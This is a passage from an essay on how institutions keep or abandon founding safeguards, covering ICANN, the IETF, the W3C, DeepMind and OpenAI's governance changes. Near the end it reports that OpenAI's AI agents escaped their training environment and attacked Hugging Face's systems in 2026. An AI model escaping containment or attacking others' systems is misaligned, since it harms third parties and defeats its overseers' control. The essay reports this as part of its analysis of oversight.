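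Auerbach, one of the elected directors, asked to inspect ICANN's corporate records, refused the conditions its managers set, and sued with help from the EFF. A California judge ruled for him in July 2002. That autumn the board met in Shanghai and "ended the seats" of the elected directors, in the words of CircleID's *A Closed And Secret Process Is Not The Answer To Reform*.

ICANN continued to invite public comments, but these were a poor substitute. John Palfrey's *The End of the Experiment* (2004) reviewed more than 100,000 of them and concluded that ICANN's other efforts to involve users in its decisions were also ineffective. Since 2010, groups representing users have chosen one voting director.

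### The end of American stewardship

The US Commerce Department supervised ICANN for its first eighteen years. The department had to approve changes to the internet's root zone and could have given the contract for managing the zone to another organization. In March 2014, less than a year after the Snowden leaks, it offered to give up this role, provided that no other government or intergovernmental body took its place.

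Many people who took part in ICANN's work did not want it to lose its supervisor, the U.S. Commerce Department, without accepting new limits. They negotiated these limits for two years, while the department still had its contract with ICANN. The bylaws that took effect in October 2016 list what ICANN may do and forbid it to do anything else. In particular, ICANN may not regulate websites and other services that use domain names, or what they publish. Its constituent groups can jointly reject its budget, veto changes to the bylaws and remove directors, including the whole board. An independent panel can rule on whether ICANN has broken its own rules.

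Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents said the handover would give authoritarian governments more influence over the internet. Four states sued to stop it, but on the last day of the contract a federal judge in Texas refused to block it.

ICANN therefore accepted tighter limits as it gained independence, which is the opposite of drift. It had an unusually strong incentive, since the government could have kept the contract until the limits were in place. Nobody could make such a bargain with the atomic energy commissioners of the 1950s.

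An early test of ICANN's narrower mission came in February 2022, when Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domain endings, have security certificates issued under them cancelled and shut down root servers in Russia. Marby (2022), ICANN's chief executive, expressed sympathy but refused. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* quotes him as saying that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority".

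Some of what Ukraine wanted was beyond ICANN's power. Other organisations issue security certificates, and ICANN runs only one of the thirteen sets of root servers. Engadget's *ICANN says it won't kick Russia off the internet* reports that Marby also wrote that no single actor could shut the internet down. He was right, but an ICANN affiliate processes changes to the root, so ICANN could at least have tried to have .ru removed. It made the unpopular choice to refuse instead of setting a precedent for every later war. Refusing cost it little money, and agreeing would have alarmed every government that depends on the root, so the refusal is only moderate evidence of restraint.

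ICANN has since applied the ban on regulating content to its own contracts. In June 2024 its board decided that registries applying for new domain endings could not include promises to restrict content in their agreements, because ICANN would have had to enforce them. The decision covers the application round scheduled for 2026, the first since 2012.

### The sale of .org

In 2002 the Internet Society won a competition to run .org, the domain traditionally used by charities and campaign groups. It created a non-profit company, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to manage it. By 2018 PIR was taking in nearly $95 million a year and passing more than $48 million of it to the Internet Society.

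In June 2019 ICANN renewed PIR's contract to run .org and removed the limits on how much it could raise prices. More than 3,000 people had submitted comments opposing the removal, and six had supported it. That November the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price, disclosed later that month, was $1.135 billion (Sullivan, 2019, *ISOC sold the .org registry to Ethos Capital for $1.1B*). Andrew Sullivan, the Internet Society's chief executive, said that investing the money would bring in roughly what PIR had been paying the society.

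Richard Barnes, one of the trustees who had voted unanimously to sell, gave the fullest defence in CircleID's *Why I Voted to Sell .ORG* (2019). He argued that the Internet Society did more good by bringing the internet to people without it than by leasing names, and that depending on one business for most of its income was risky. Ethos said it would raise prices by no more than 10 per cent a year on average, which could take the wholesale price to about $26 after ten years. If it tried to raise them faster, domain owners would have six months' notice and could renew for ten years at the old rate during that time.

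In a reply beneath the article, one critic pointed out that the registry had to notify only the registrars, who might not tell their customers. Auerbach, the former ICANN director, also replied, noting that a price rising by 10 per cent a year would reach about $175 after thirty years. He cited estimates that running the registry cost less than a dollar per name. In his view, the Internet Society was taking money from other charities because it thought its own goals were better than theirs.

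The finances help explain the suspicion. The Internet Society could reasonably hope to replace $48 million a year by earning about 4.2 per cent on the $1.135 billion sale price. If PIR's surplus stayed the same, the buyers would also earn about 4.2 per cent, but they would have to pay tax and the interest on a $360 million loan out of it. They needed PIR to earn more or spend less. Charging $26 instead of $10 for each of the roughly 10.5 million .org names would bring in an extra $168 million a year if every owner stayed.

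The sale's opponents included 824 non-profit organisations, members of Congress and ICANN's own advisory committee for internet users. EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) quotes Marc Rotenberg, a former chairman of PIR's board who had criticised the EFF's wiretap bargain in 1994, calling the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process". None of these opponents could stop the sale. Sullivan told an interviewer that most people did not care about it, and according to the headline of The Register's *Internet Society CEO* (2019), only a court order would prevent it.

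The Internet Society needed ICANN's consent because PIR's contract required it for a change of control. ICANN could not withhold consent unreasonably. It first asked for more information on 9 December 2019 and kept extending its deadline.

To win approval, Ethos and PIR offered binding commitments to cap prices until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and users' data. PIR's board would have had to approve the council's members, which ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives as a reason to doubt that the council would be independent of the owners.

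ICANN is a California charity, which gave the state's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, power over it that the other opponents lacked. He sent ICANN a subpoena in January 2020. On 15 April, he wrote in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020) that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" in light of its founding articles. He objected that Ethos had no track record and would not identify the new services meant to pay for the loan. He added that the registry contract renewed almost automatically, so charities would have little protection if the new owner performed badly.

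ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April. It did not want to replace a non-profit company that had run .org responsibly for almost twenty years with an indebted one that owed duties to investors. The board did not know who some of those investors were or what stakes they held. It also did not want to police the new company's promises. It said Becerra's letter was one consideration but had not determined the outcome. PIR's conversion into a business also needed approval from a court in Pennsylvania, where PIR was incorporated, and the court had not yet given it.

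The letter probably mattered more than ICANN admitted. A year earlier, when no official with power over it was asking questions, ICANN had overridden thousands of objections to lifting the price limits. Domain Name Wire thought ICANN was worried that Becerra might take action beyond this deal. But ICANN had begun demanding information more than six weeks before his subpoena, so he did not create its doubts.

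After Becerra put pressure on ICANN, it stopped the Internet Society from selling .org. The Internet Society's trustees had all supported the sale. They had promised in 2002 to run .org for the non-commercial community, and they had learned nothing new about what that community needed. What had changed was the size of the offer. This meets the test for drift, though in an unusual form, because the Internet Society wanted to exchange its power for money rather than extend it. Its trustees thought they were serving a larger mission, but that reasoning could be used to justify almost any sale.

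Sullivan (2020), in *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On*, accused ICANN of acting as "a regulator it was never intended to be". This objection is serious after the 2016 reforms, because a body may exceed its own limits when it restrains others. But PIR had signed a contract that gave ICANN a say, and ICANN said that its decision applied only to this transaction. Sullivan also announced that PIR was no longer for sale. The Internet Society has kept PIR, and in 2026 it was still electing its trustees in the usual way.

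In December 2022, in a case brought by the registrar Namecheap, the independent panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws by removing the price limits without enough openness. The panel could only recommend a remedy, and ICANN did not simply restore the limits.

### Refusing to design wiretaps

The IETF has no members and no formal votes. Anyone can join its mailing lists and argue about a draft, and a draft becomes a standard only if the chairs judge that it has rough consensus. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's designers, summed up the culture as "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." That year many IETF engineers rebelled when a senior committee, the Internet Architecture Board, tried to steer them towards another organisation's design for internet addresses, and the committee lost its power to approve standards.

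The IETF publishes its documents as numbered "requests for comments" (RFCs). Baker and Carpenter (1996), the heads of its two leading committees, opposed export controls, limits on key length and key escrow in RFC 1984, *IAB and IESG Statement on Cryptographic Technology and the Internet*. They warned that attackers might go after the stored keys, and that criminals could defeat escrow by encrypting a message with another method first. Escrow also made little sense across borders, because a company trading between two countries would have to satisfy both governments, and neither would want the other to hold the keys.

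In 1999 the IETF was writing standards for telephone calls over the internet, and some participants asked whether to include wiretap features. Telephone companies had long built these into their equipment, often because the law required it. Close to 500 people subscribed to a mailing list on the question, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Some said that governments had no right to wiretap. Others thought wiretapping would happen somewhere, so the people who had developed the technology should do it well. In a show of hands, many opposed adding the features and few supported them, but a sizeable group abstained.

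In RFC 2804, IETF (2000) announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Its reasons were mostly technical. National laws differed too much for an international body to serve them all, and a hidden wiretapping function would make every system more complex and therefore less secure, even when unused. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong, because its participants disagreed and a standard cannot be written to detect whether an act is moral. This probably made the policy last longer, since engineers who supported police wiretaps could still accept that they did not belong in these standards.

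The policy did not stop companies from building wiretaps, and it was little burden to Cisco. In 2004 Fred Baker, who had signed RFC 2804 as the IETF's chairman, co-wrote a description of Cisco's wiretap design, which appeared for information in the IETF's own series. Baker (2005) reminded a mailing list of this in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*. Publishing the design was consistent with RFC 2804, which encouraged people to describe such designs openly so that others could find the flaws.

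The Snowden leaks led the IETF to go further. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the participants' agreement that mass surveillance was a technical attack, and that designers should make it harder or impossible where they could. The motive did not matter, since a protocol cannot block criminals while allowing well-meaning eavesdroppers to use the same technique. Designers had to be able to explain how they had considered surveillance, but they were not to make networks unmanageable. The IETF had gone from declining to help eavesdroppers to working against them. This stricter rule was a justified response to learning how much eavesdropping was going on.

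In 2015, as governments again discussed access to encrypted messages, participants proposed raising RFC 1984 from an informational statement to a Best Current Practice, the IETF's category for agreed policy. According to the IESG's *Document Action*, they considered rewriting it but left the text unchanged, partly to affirm that the position had not changed and partly to keep the number, which recalls George Orwell's novel.

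### The data-centre operators

The IETF faced more pressure over TLS, the standard that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In older versions, a website could use one long-lived secret key to set up every connection. Anyone with a copy of the key could record the traffic and decrypt it later. Banks and other large organisations put copies on their monitoring equipment to trace faults and detect fraud. The designers of version 1.3 removed this method. The two computers instead agree on a new key for each connection and then discard it, so a stolen long-term key can't be used to decrypt earlier traffic.

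The operators complained that they would lose monitoring tools they relied on. Fenter (2018), in *Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption*, called this monitoring "mission critical". The operators' first proposal, in 2017, was to let a server inside a data centre reuse part of its key, so that the monitoring equipment could hold a copy. Opponents answered that no technical barrier would confine the method to data centres, and that a website could use it to expose its visitors' traffic.

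A revised proposal required the computer at the other end to agree. Before the group discussed it in March 2018, one participant objected in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018) to giving the subject any time, because the group had already debated it at length without agreeing to work on it. Another replied that the group hadn't agreed to stop discussing it either, so the group heard the operators.

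The minutes (IETF, 2018) record several objections. A computer that agreed to share its key could not know who else would receive it, and a government might order operators to hand keys over. If both computers really were in one data centre, the operator could arrange something between them without changing TLS. One speaker asked what the point of the proposal was if browsers did not want to implement it. The chairs then asked people to hum for or against the proposal, a way to gauge opinion without counting votes, and found no consensus to adopt it.

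The operators could turn to ETSI, a European standards body, which that October published a variant of TLS for data centres in *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018). IETF's *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, a draft by one of the opponents, accused ETSI of deliberately weakening TLS and urged browsers to refuse connections to servers that appeared to use the variant. IETF's *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal comment on its website, had already noted that operators could deploy their method without anyone's approval. It argued that they should get a separate solution because they might otherwise delay adopting TLS 1.3.

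Because decisions required consensus, the operators' proposal would fail unless they persuaded most of the room. Open mailing lists also prevented a company from settling the matter privately with a few officials, as the NSA had done with the random number generator Dual EC. But the consensus rule can also block good changes, and it favours people whose employers pay them to spend years on mailing lists.

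The lack of enforcement power also helped by making the IETF less useful to corrupt. A government that captured the IETF could not make anyone install a wiretap, so putting legal duties on companies was more useful, as the United States did when it extended its wiretap law to broadband in 2005. The IETF also had less to lose by refusing, and it lost little money when it did, partly because fees from .org helped to support it. Its record is therefore good, but took less sacrifice than it appears to have. It mainly risked losing influence, and it lost little because the browser makers adopted TLS 1.3 as written.

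Both RFC 1984 and RFC 7258 remain Best Current Practice, and more than 1,500 people took part in the IETF's March 2026 meeting, in Shenzhen and online. But people still dispute what counts as consensus. In 2025 the TLS group adopted a draft for using one of NIST's new post-quantum methods without an older method as a safeguard. Supporters regard the single method as secure and simpler. Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who had sued the government over export controls, complained that the chairs had declared consensus over substantial opposition and that the NSA wanted this outcome. The responsible IETF official rejected his complaint. If Bernstein is right, the weak point of an open process is the person who decides whether the group has reached consensus.

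### Copy protection in the browser

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, founded the W3C in 1994 to keep the web open to everyone. Unlike the IETF, it has paying members. By 2017 there were more than 400, many of them large companies. In 2004, after public protests against a plan to allow patent fees in web standards, it adopted a policy that generally requires companies that help write a standard to license their patents on it for free.

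Film studios and streaming services wanted browsers to play videos that viewers could not copy. Viewers had previously needed separate, often insecure plug-ins. The W3C standardised Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which lets a web page pass a scrambled video to copy-protection software on the viewer's device. It left the software itself to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which keep its workings secret.

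Work on EME began in 2013. According to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard*, the key editors worked or had worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix. By 2016 all the main browsers included EME, although the W3C had not approved it. Berners-Lee argued in February 2017 that if the W3C refused, the browser makers would carry on outside it. He said approval would at least keep the system compatible across browsers and let the W3C's experts improve its privacy, security and accessibility for disabled people.

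Critics attacked both the premise and the conclusion of this form of the rival argument. The Free Software Foundation's Day Against DRM campaign objected, in *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards*, that viewers would still depend on proprietary software, since EME does nothing without it. American law can punish people for breaking copy protection even for a lawful purpose, such as looking for security flaws. The EFF was prepared to accept EME if members promised not to use such laws against researchers and others acting lawfully, much as they already promised not to charge for patents.

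The proposal exposed a difficulty for Berners-Lee. If the W3C's approval didn't matter to the studios, refusing it would have done them no harm, but they would also have had little reason to want it. If it did matter, the W3C could have asked for the promise in return. Its approval probably mattered a good deal in 2013 and much less by 2017, after the browsers had gone ahead. In that case, the W3C lost its bargaining power by working on the standard for four years before settling the conditions.

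The EFF complained in its appeal that the W3C had never asked its members to decide on the promise. The members voted on the appeal in September 2017. W3C (2017) reports that 108 supported publishing EME, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Fewer than half of the members voted, and about 58 per cent of those voting were in favour. The EFF then resigned from the W3C. According to Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017), the EFF had regarded copy protection as unavoidable and had asked only for protection of lawful uses.

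Supporters fairly argue that EME is safer for viewers than plug-ins were, and that nobody has to implement it. But in 2019 Samuel Maddock, who was developing a small open-source browser, reported that Google had refused him a licence for its copy-protection software, so his browser could not play films from the major services. Although the standard was open, a browser maker still needed a competitor's permission to use it fully.

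The W3C and the IETF had both heard that companies would go elsewhere if refused, and in both cases the companies could have done so. The main difference was which companies were asking. Browser makers had built EME themselves, so if the W3C had refused, it would have been left with a standard that browsers ignored. The operators who wanted to decrypt TLS did not make browsers, and browser makers had no interest in helping them.

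EME remains a W3C standard, and a working group has been drafting a second version. Universities and research institutes hosted the W3C until January 2023, when it became an independent non-profit organisation. Berners-Lee, as director, used to make the final decisions on members' formal objections, but a council drawn from the W3C's elected advisers and staff leadership now does.

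## How have the founding safeguards of OpenAI and DeepMind fared?

The W3C could not keep copy protection out of web browsers because other organisations made the browsers. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI planned to build the dangerous technology themselves, so they would not have to persuade another manufacturer to be careful, but they would have to restrain their own companies while spending other people's money.

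### What the founders feared

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Hassabis has said that when researchers came close to it, it might be best to pause and analyse the systems in detail. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing both men, speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders and, with nobody racing them, have time to check their work.

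OpenAI's founders feared that Google would gain such a lead. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said the world would need a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI also said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added limits that were easier to break. It promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. It also said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it, typically once the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

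### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had asked that Google not put DeepMind's technology to military use and that an ethics board oversee how Google used it. Google never published the names of the board's members. By later accounts, the board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk attending, and did not meet again. That December, Musk, one of DeepMind's overseers, helped found OpenAI, a competitor.

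DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google. They wanted a structure like a non-profit's, arguing that no single company should control the most powerful AI. In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks had ended without such a structure. Google could fairly respond that it had paid for DeepMind's work. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost £477 million and its parent company forgave £1.1 billion of its debt.

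The order of events probably decided how much independence DeepMind kept. ICANN accepted limits on its power while the US government could still refuse to make it independent. DeepMind's founders sold their company first and asked for most of their independence afterwards, when they had little to withhold except their own labour. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and assigned the combined group to work on Google's commercial models.

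The ban on military use lasted longer. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and a Google executive, James Manyika, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security.

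Google made this change openly, but its main reason was a version of the rival argument. Google already had foreign competitors when it wrote the list, and Hassabis and Manyika did not say that AI weapons had become less dangerous. But they could point to the war in Ukraine as new evidence that democracies needed better weapons, so this is a less clear case of drift than the Lagoona Beach permit. It also doesn't fit well with the theory that new recruits change an institution's aims, because Hassabis had secured the original ban and helped to announce its end, while about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 urging Google to give up its military contracts.

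### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI had no parent company and, as a charity, no shareholders. In 2017, Altman said that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes against him. OpenAI's founding backers pledged $1 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), cash donations came to $137 million, and by 2019 its leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion.

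That year they set up a company that could take investment, with the non-profit in charge of it. OpenAI (2019) described several protections:

- The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and only the others could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
- Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stake.
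- The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and later ones would negotiate their own limits. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI had a good case that it had kept its original stance. It had already said in its Charter that it expected to need substantial resources, and that advocacy alone would not be enough without a place at the cutting edge. Its leaders argue that advanced AI turned out to need more computing than donors would ever have paid for, and that selling products taught them things about safety that they could not have learned in a laboratory.

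The argument's weakness is its assumption that OpenAI itself must build the technology. OpenAI had said in its Charter that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. A laboratory that could not afford the largest models could still have studied how to control them, tested other companies' models or advised governments. It would have had less influence, though nobody can say how much less.

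OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was meant to do more than share the proceeds. The company explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not want an incentive to seek unlimited profit and so risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. A cap of 100 times the investment is a weak restraint for most of a company's life, because it has no effect until the company is enormously successful.

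### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board used its main power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (O'Brien, 2023). Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, later testified that the four doubted they could trust what he told them. She also testified that they had growing doubts about whether the non-profit was really overseeing the company, when the stakes for safety were about to rise (Mendocino Voice, 2026).

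Altman returned as chief executive five days later. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered to hire them. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied that he had demanded Altman's return. But he acknowledged preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, changed sides within three days. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

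No court had limited the OpenAI board's authority, and the directors could legally dismiss anyone, but they could not make the staff stay. Many employees had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and that sale was unlikely if the company fell apart. They had all signed the agreement that put the Charter ahead of their stakes, but it did not oblige them to work for a chief executive they didn't want. Michels had described the same kind of power in the Italian deputies who resigned and were then re-elected.

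Altman's dismissal was a poor test of whether OpenAI's stance on safety had changed, because the directors did not accuse him of a particular unsafe decision. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. McCauley's testimony still suggests a connection to safety, since directors cannot oversee it if they doubt what the chief executive tells them. Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". The directors also weakened their position by giving the public and the staff almost no explanation.

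During the crisis, the board also approached Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger. Sutskever confirmed the talks at the trial, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. These talks are the closest it has publicly come to doing so, although the directors were trying to solve a leadership crisis rather than responding to a rival's success.

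### A fifth of the computing

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the next four years.

This promise was more specific than most in the Charter, but it applied only to the computing OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall from 20 to 2 per cent. Outsiders also could not check how much the team received.

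Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power, and former members told reporters that the company had repeatedly refused their requests. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

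Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints the reply in which Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence and that practical experience could help. They reasoned that people find a system's flaws faster when many of them use it. That is a respectable view of how to do safety research, and OpenAI continued some of the work in other teams. But it does not explain why the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a different method ten months earlier.

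### The plan to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its for-profit company run the operations and business, while the non-profit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Its leaders said that the cost of staying at the frontier had risen to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that investors providing that much money wanted ordinary shares. Investors had also made some of their funding conditional on a new structure.

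The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the original plan would have stopped the non-profit from overseeing the business, and OpenAI changed it after the two officials intervened. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the non-profit would stay in control and acknowledged that talks with both offices had contributed to the decision.

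OpenAI would have given up its central safeguard, control by its non-profit, if nobody had objected, and its reasons concerned the cost of raising capital. This meets the test for drift. The argument that the change was necessary to attract investment also became weaker when investors later valued OpenAI at $852 billion with the non-profit still formally in charge.

OpenAI did remove its cap on investors' profits. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones. Competition had indeed grown, but if it keeps profits modest, a high cap never takes effect. Investors gain from removing the cap only if OpenAI might succeed on the scale that had worried its founders.

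OpenAI completed its reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares that *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) values at about $130 billion. These made up 26 per cent of the company. Down To Earth reports that Microsoft held 27 per cent and that employees and other investors held 47 per cent. The Foundation can use some of this wealth now, whereas under the profit cap it might have received nothing for decades.

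An example with invented numbers shows what the Foundation gave up in return. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and employees to $600 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps, but a 26 per cent share would give it $104 billion. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the Foundation would have received $2.4 trillion under the caps, against $780 billion from its shares. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $811 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value passes a set milestone, which narrows the gap, but the new arrangement is still better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and better for investors if it does extremely well.

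### The attorneys general's conditions

The two attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted a set of conditions. The main ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
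- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

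These limits are more precise than anything in the Charter, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about them. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. But the Foundation holds its powers through a special class of shares, and its own board can give those up. The attorney general would then have the 21 days to act. Becerra, an earlier attorney general, stopped the sale of .org with less to rely on, so the outcome would depend partly on whether the attorney general wanted to intervene.

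The main weakness is that almost the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors serve the Foundation alone. Overruling the company would take six votes, so at least four would have to come from people who also direct the company. Members of both boards must take annual training on where their duties lie. Defenders of the overlap can also argue that directors who know the business from the inside are harder to mislead, and the board that dismissed Altman complained of being misled.

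One of the two is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano joined him in September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he had also joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. He wrote that the problem remained difficult and that the committee's job was "more important and more challenging than ever".

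*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a response to bad publicity. That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general opened an investigation. Bad publicity may explain the timing, but OpenAI could have met the condition with someone less likely to object. In July it had appointed two finance executives, who sit on both boards.

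The 2019 rule on conflicted directors dealt with stakes in OpenAI itself, but OpenAI's leaders still have conflicts of interest through stakes in other companies. *OpenAI Report Card* cites court evidence that Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned stakes.

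### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity", and asked the court to remove them, undo the reorganisation and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the non-profit. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

Some of the evidence was awkward for OpenAI, including an old journal in which Brockman had asked himself what would bring him a billion dollars and called a plan to take the non-profit from Musk "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman answered that Musk's lawyer had taken the notes out of context. CNA's *Musk vs OpenAI* reports that Brockman's shares were worth about $30 billion by then.

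Musk, however, was a poor advocate for the founding limits. Altman testified that Musk had demanded 90 per cent of the equity in 2017 and had refused to commit in writing to sharing control. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company, left when he could not control it, and sued only after founding a competitor (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

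On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

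Gradual change is hard to challenge under a time limit like this. A donor who sued in 2019 could have complained only about a capped-profit company under a charity's control, and OpenAI would have had a good defence. By 2024 there was much more to complain about, but the jury decided that Musk had known enough years earlier. The age of the earlier changes did not matter to the attorneys general in 2025, because OpenAI needed them not to object to a new transaction.

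### Helping a rival and limiting everyone

OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the condition for the help it promised. The promise is hard to apply because OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to success. OpenAI's founders also wrote the promise with a single leader in mind. In his 2025 letter, Altman named Anthropic and Musk's xAI as other laboratories working towards artificial general intelligence. If several companies are about equally close, each can say that no rival is far enough ahead to deserve its help.

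*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles and left out the promise. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside for a safer rival. However, the 2018 Charter remained on OpenAI's website, and the agreement with California requires the company to publish it. Altman promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why he left out the earlier promise.

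OpenAI had already dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to the filing for 2024, which cut the statement from several sentences to one. This is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because the remaining sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which put safety in the next sentence. The loss of a promise to stop competing matters more, because keeping that promise would have required OpenAI to give something up.

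OpenAI did make one sacrifice for safety in September 2026, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, so the company was responding to evidence about the danger. California's investigation had also just begun, which makes it harder to know whether OpenAI would have paused without outside scrutiny.

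On 30 November, Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for limits on every leading laboratory. They proposed a series of thresholds for how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other laboratories to say the same.

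They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half, and the word after that one eighth, the average (the square root of their product) is one quarter. The perplexity is 1 divided by that average, or 4, and better models score lower. The measure is simple, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the figures come from its internal code.

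The limits would slow OpenAI as well as its competitors, so the proposal is some evidence that its leaders mean what they say about rivals. But in 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing under certain conditions whatever anyone else did, while the new limits depend on an agreement that does not exist. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded it.

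## Has Anthropic kept its founding commitments?

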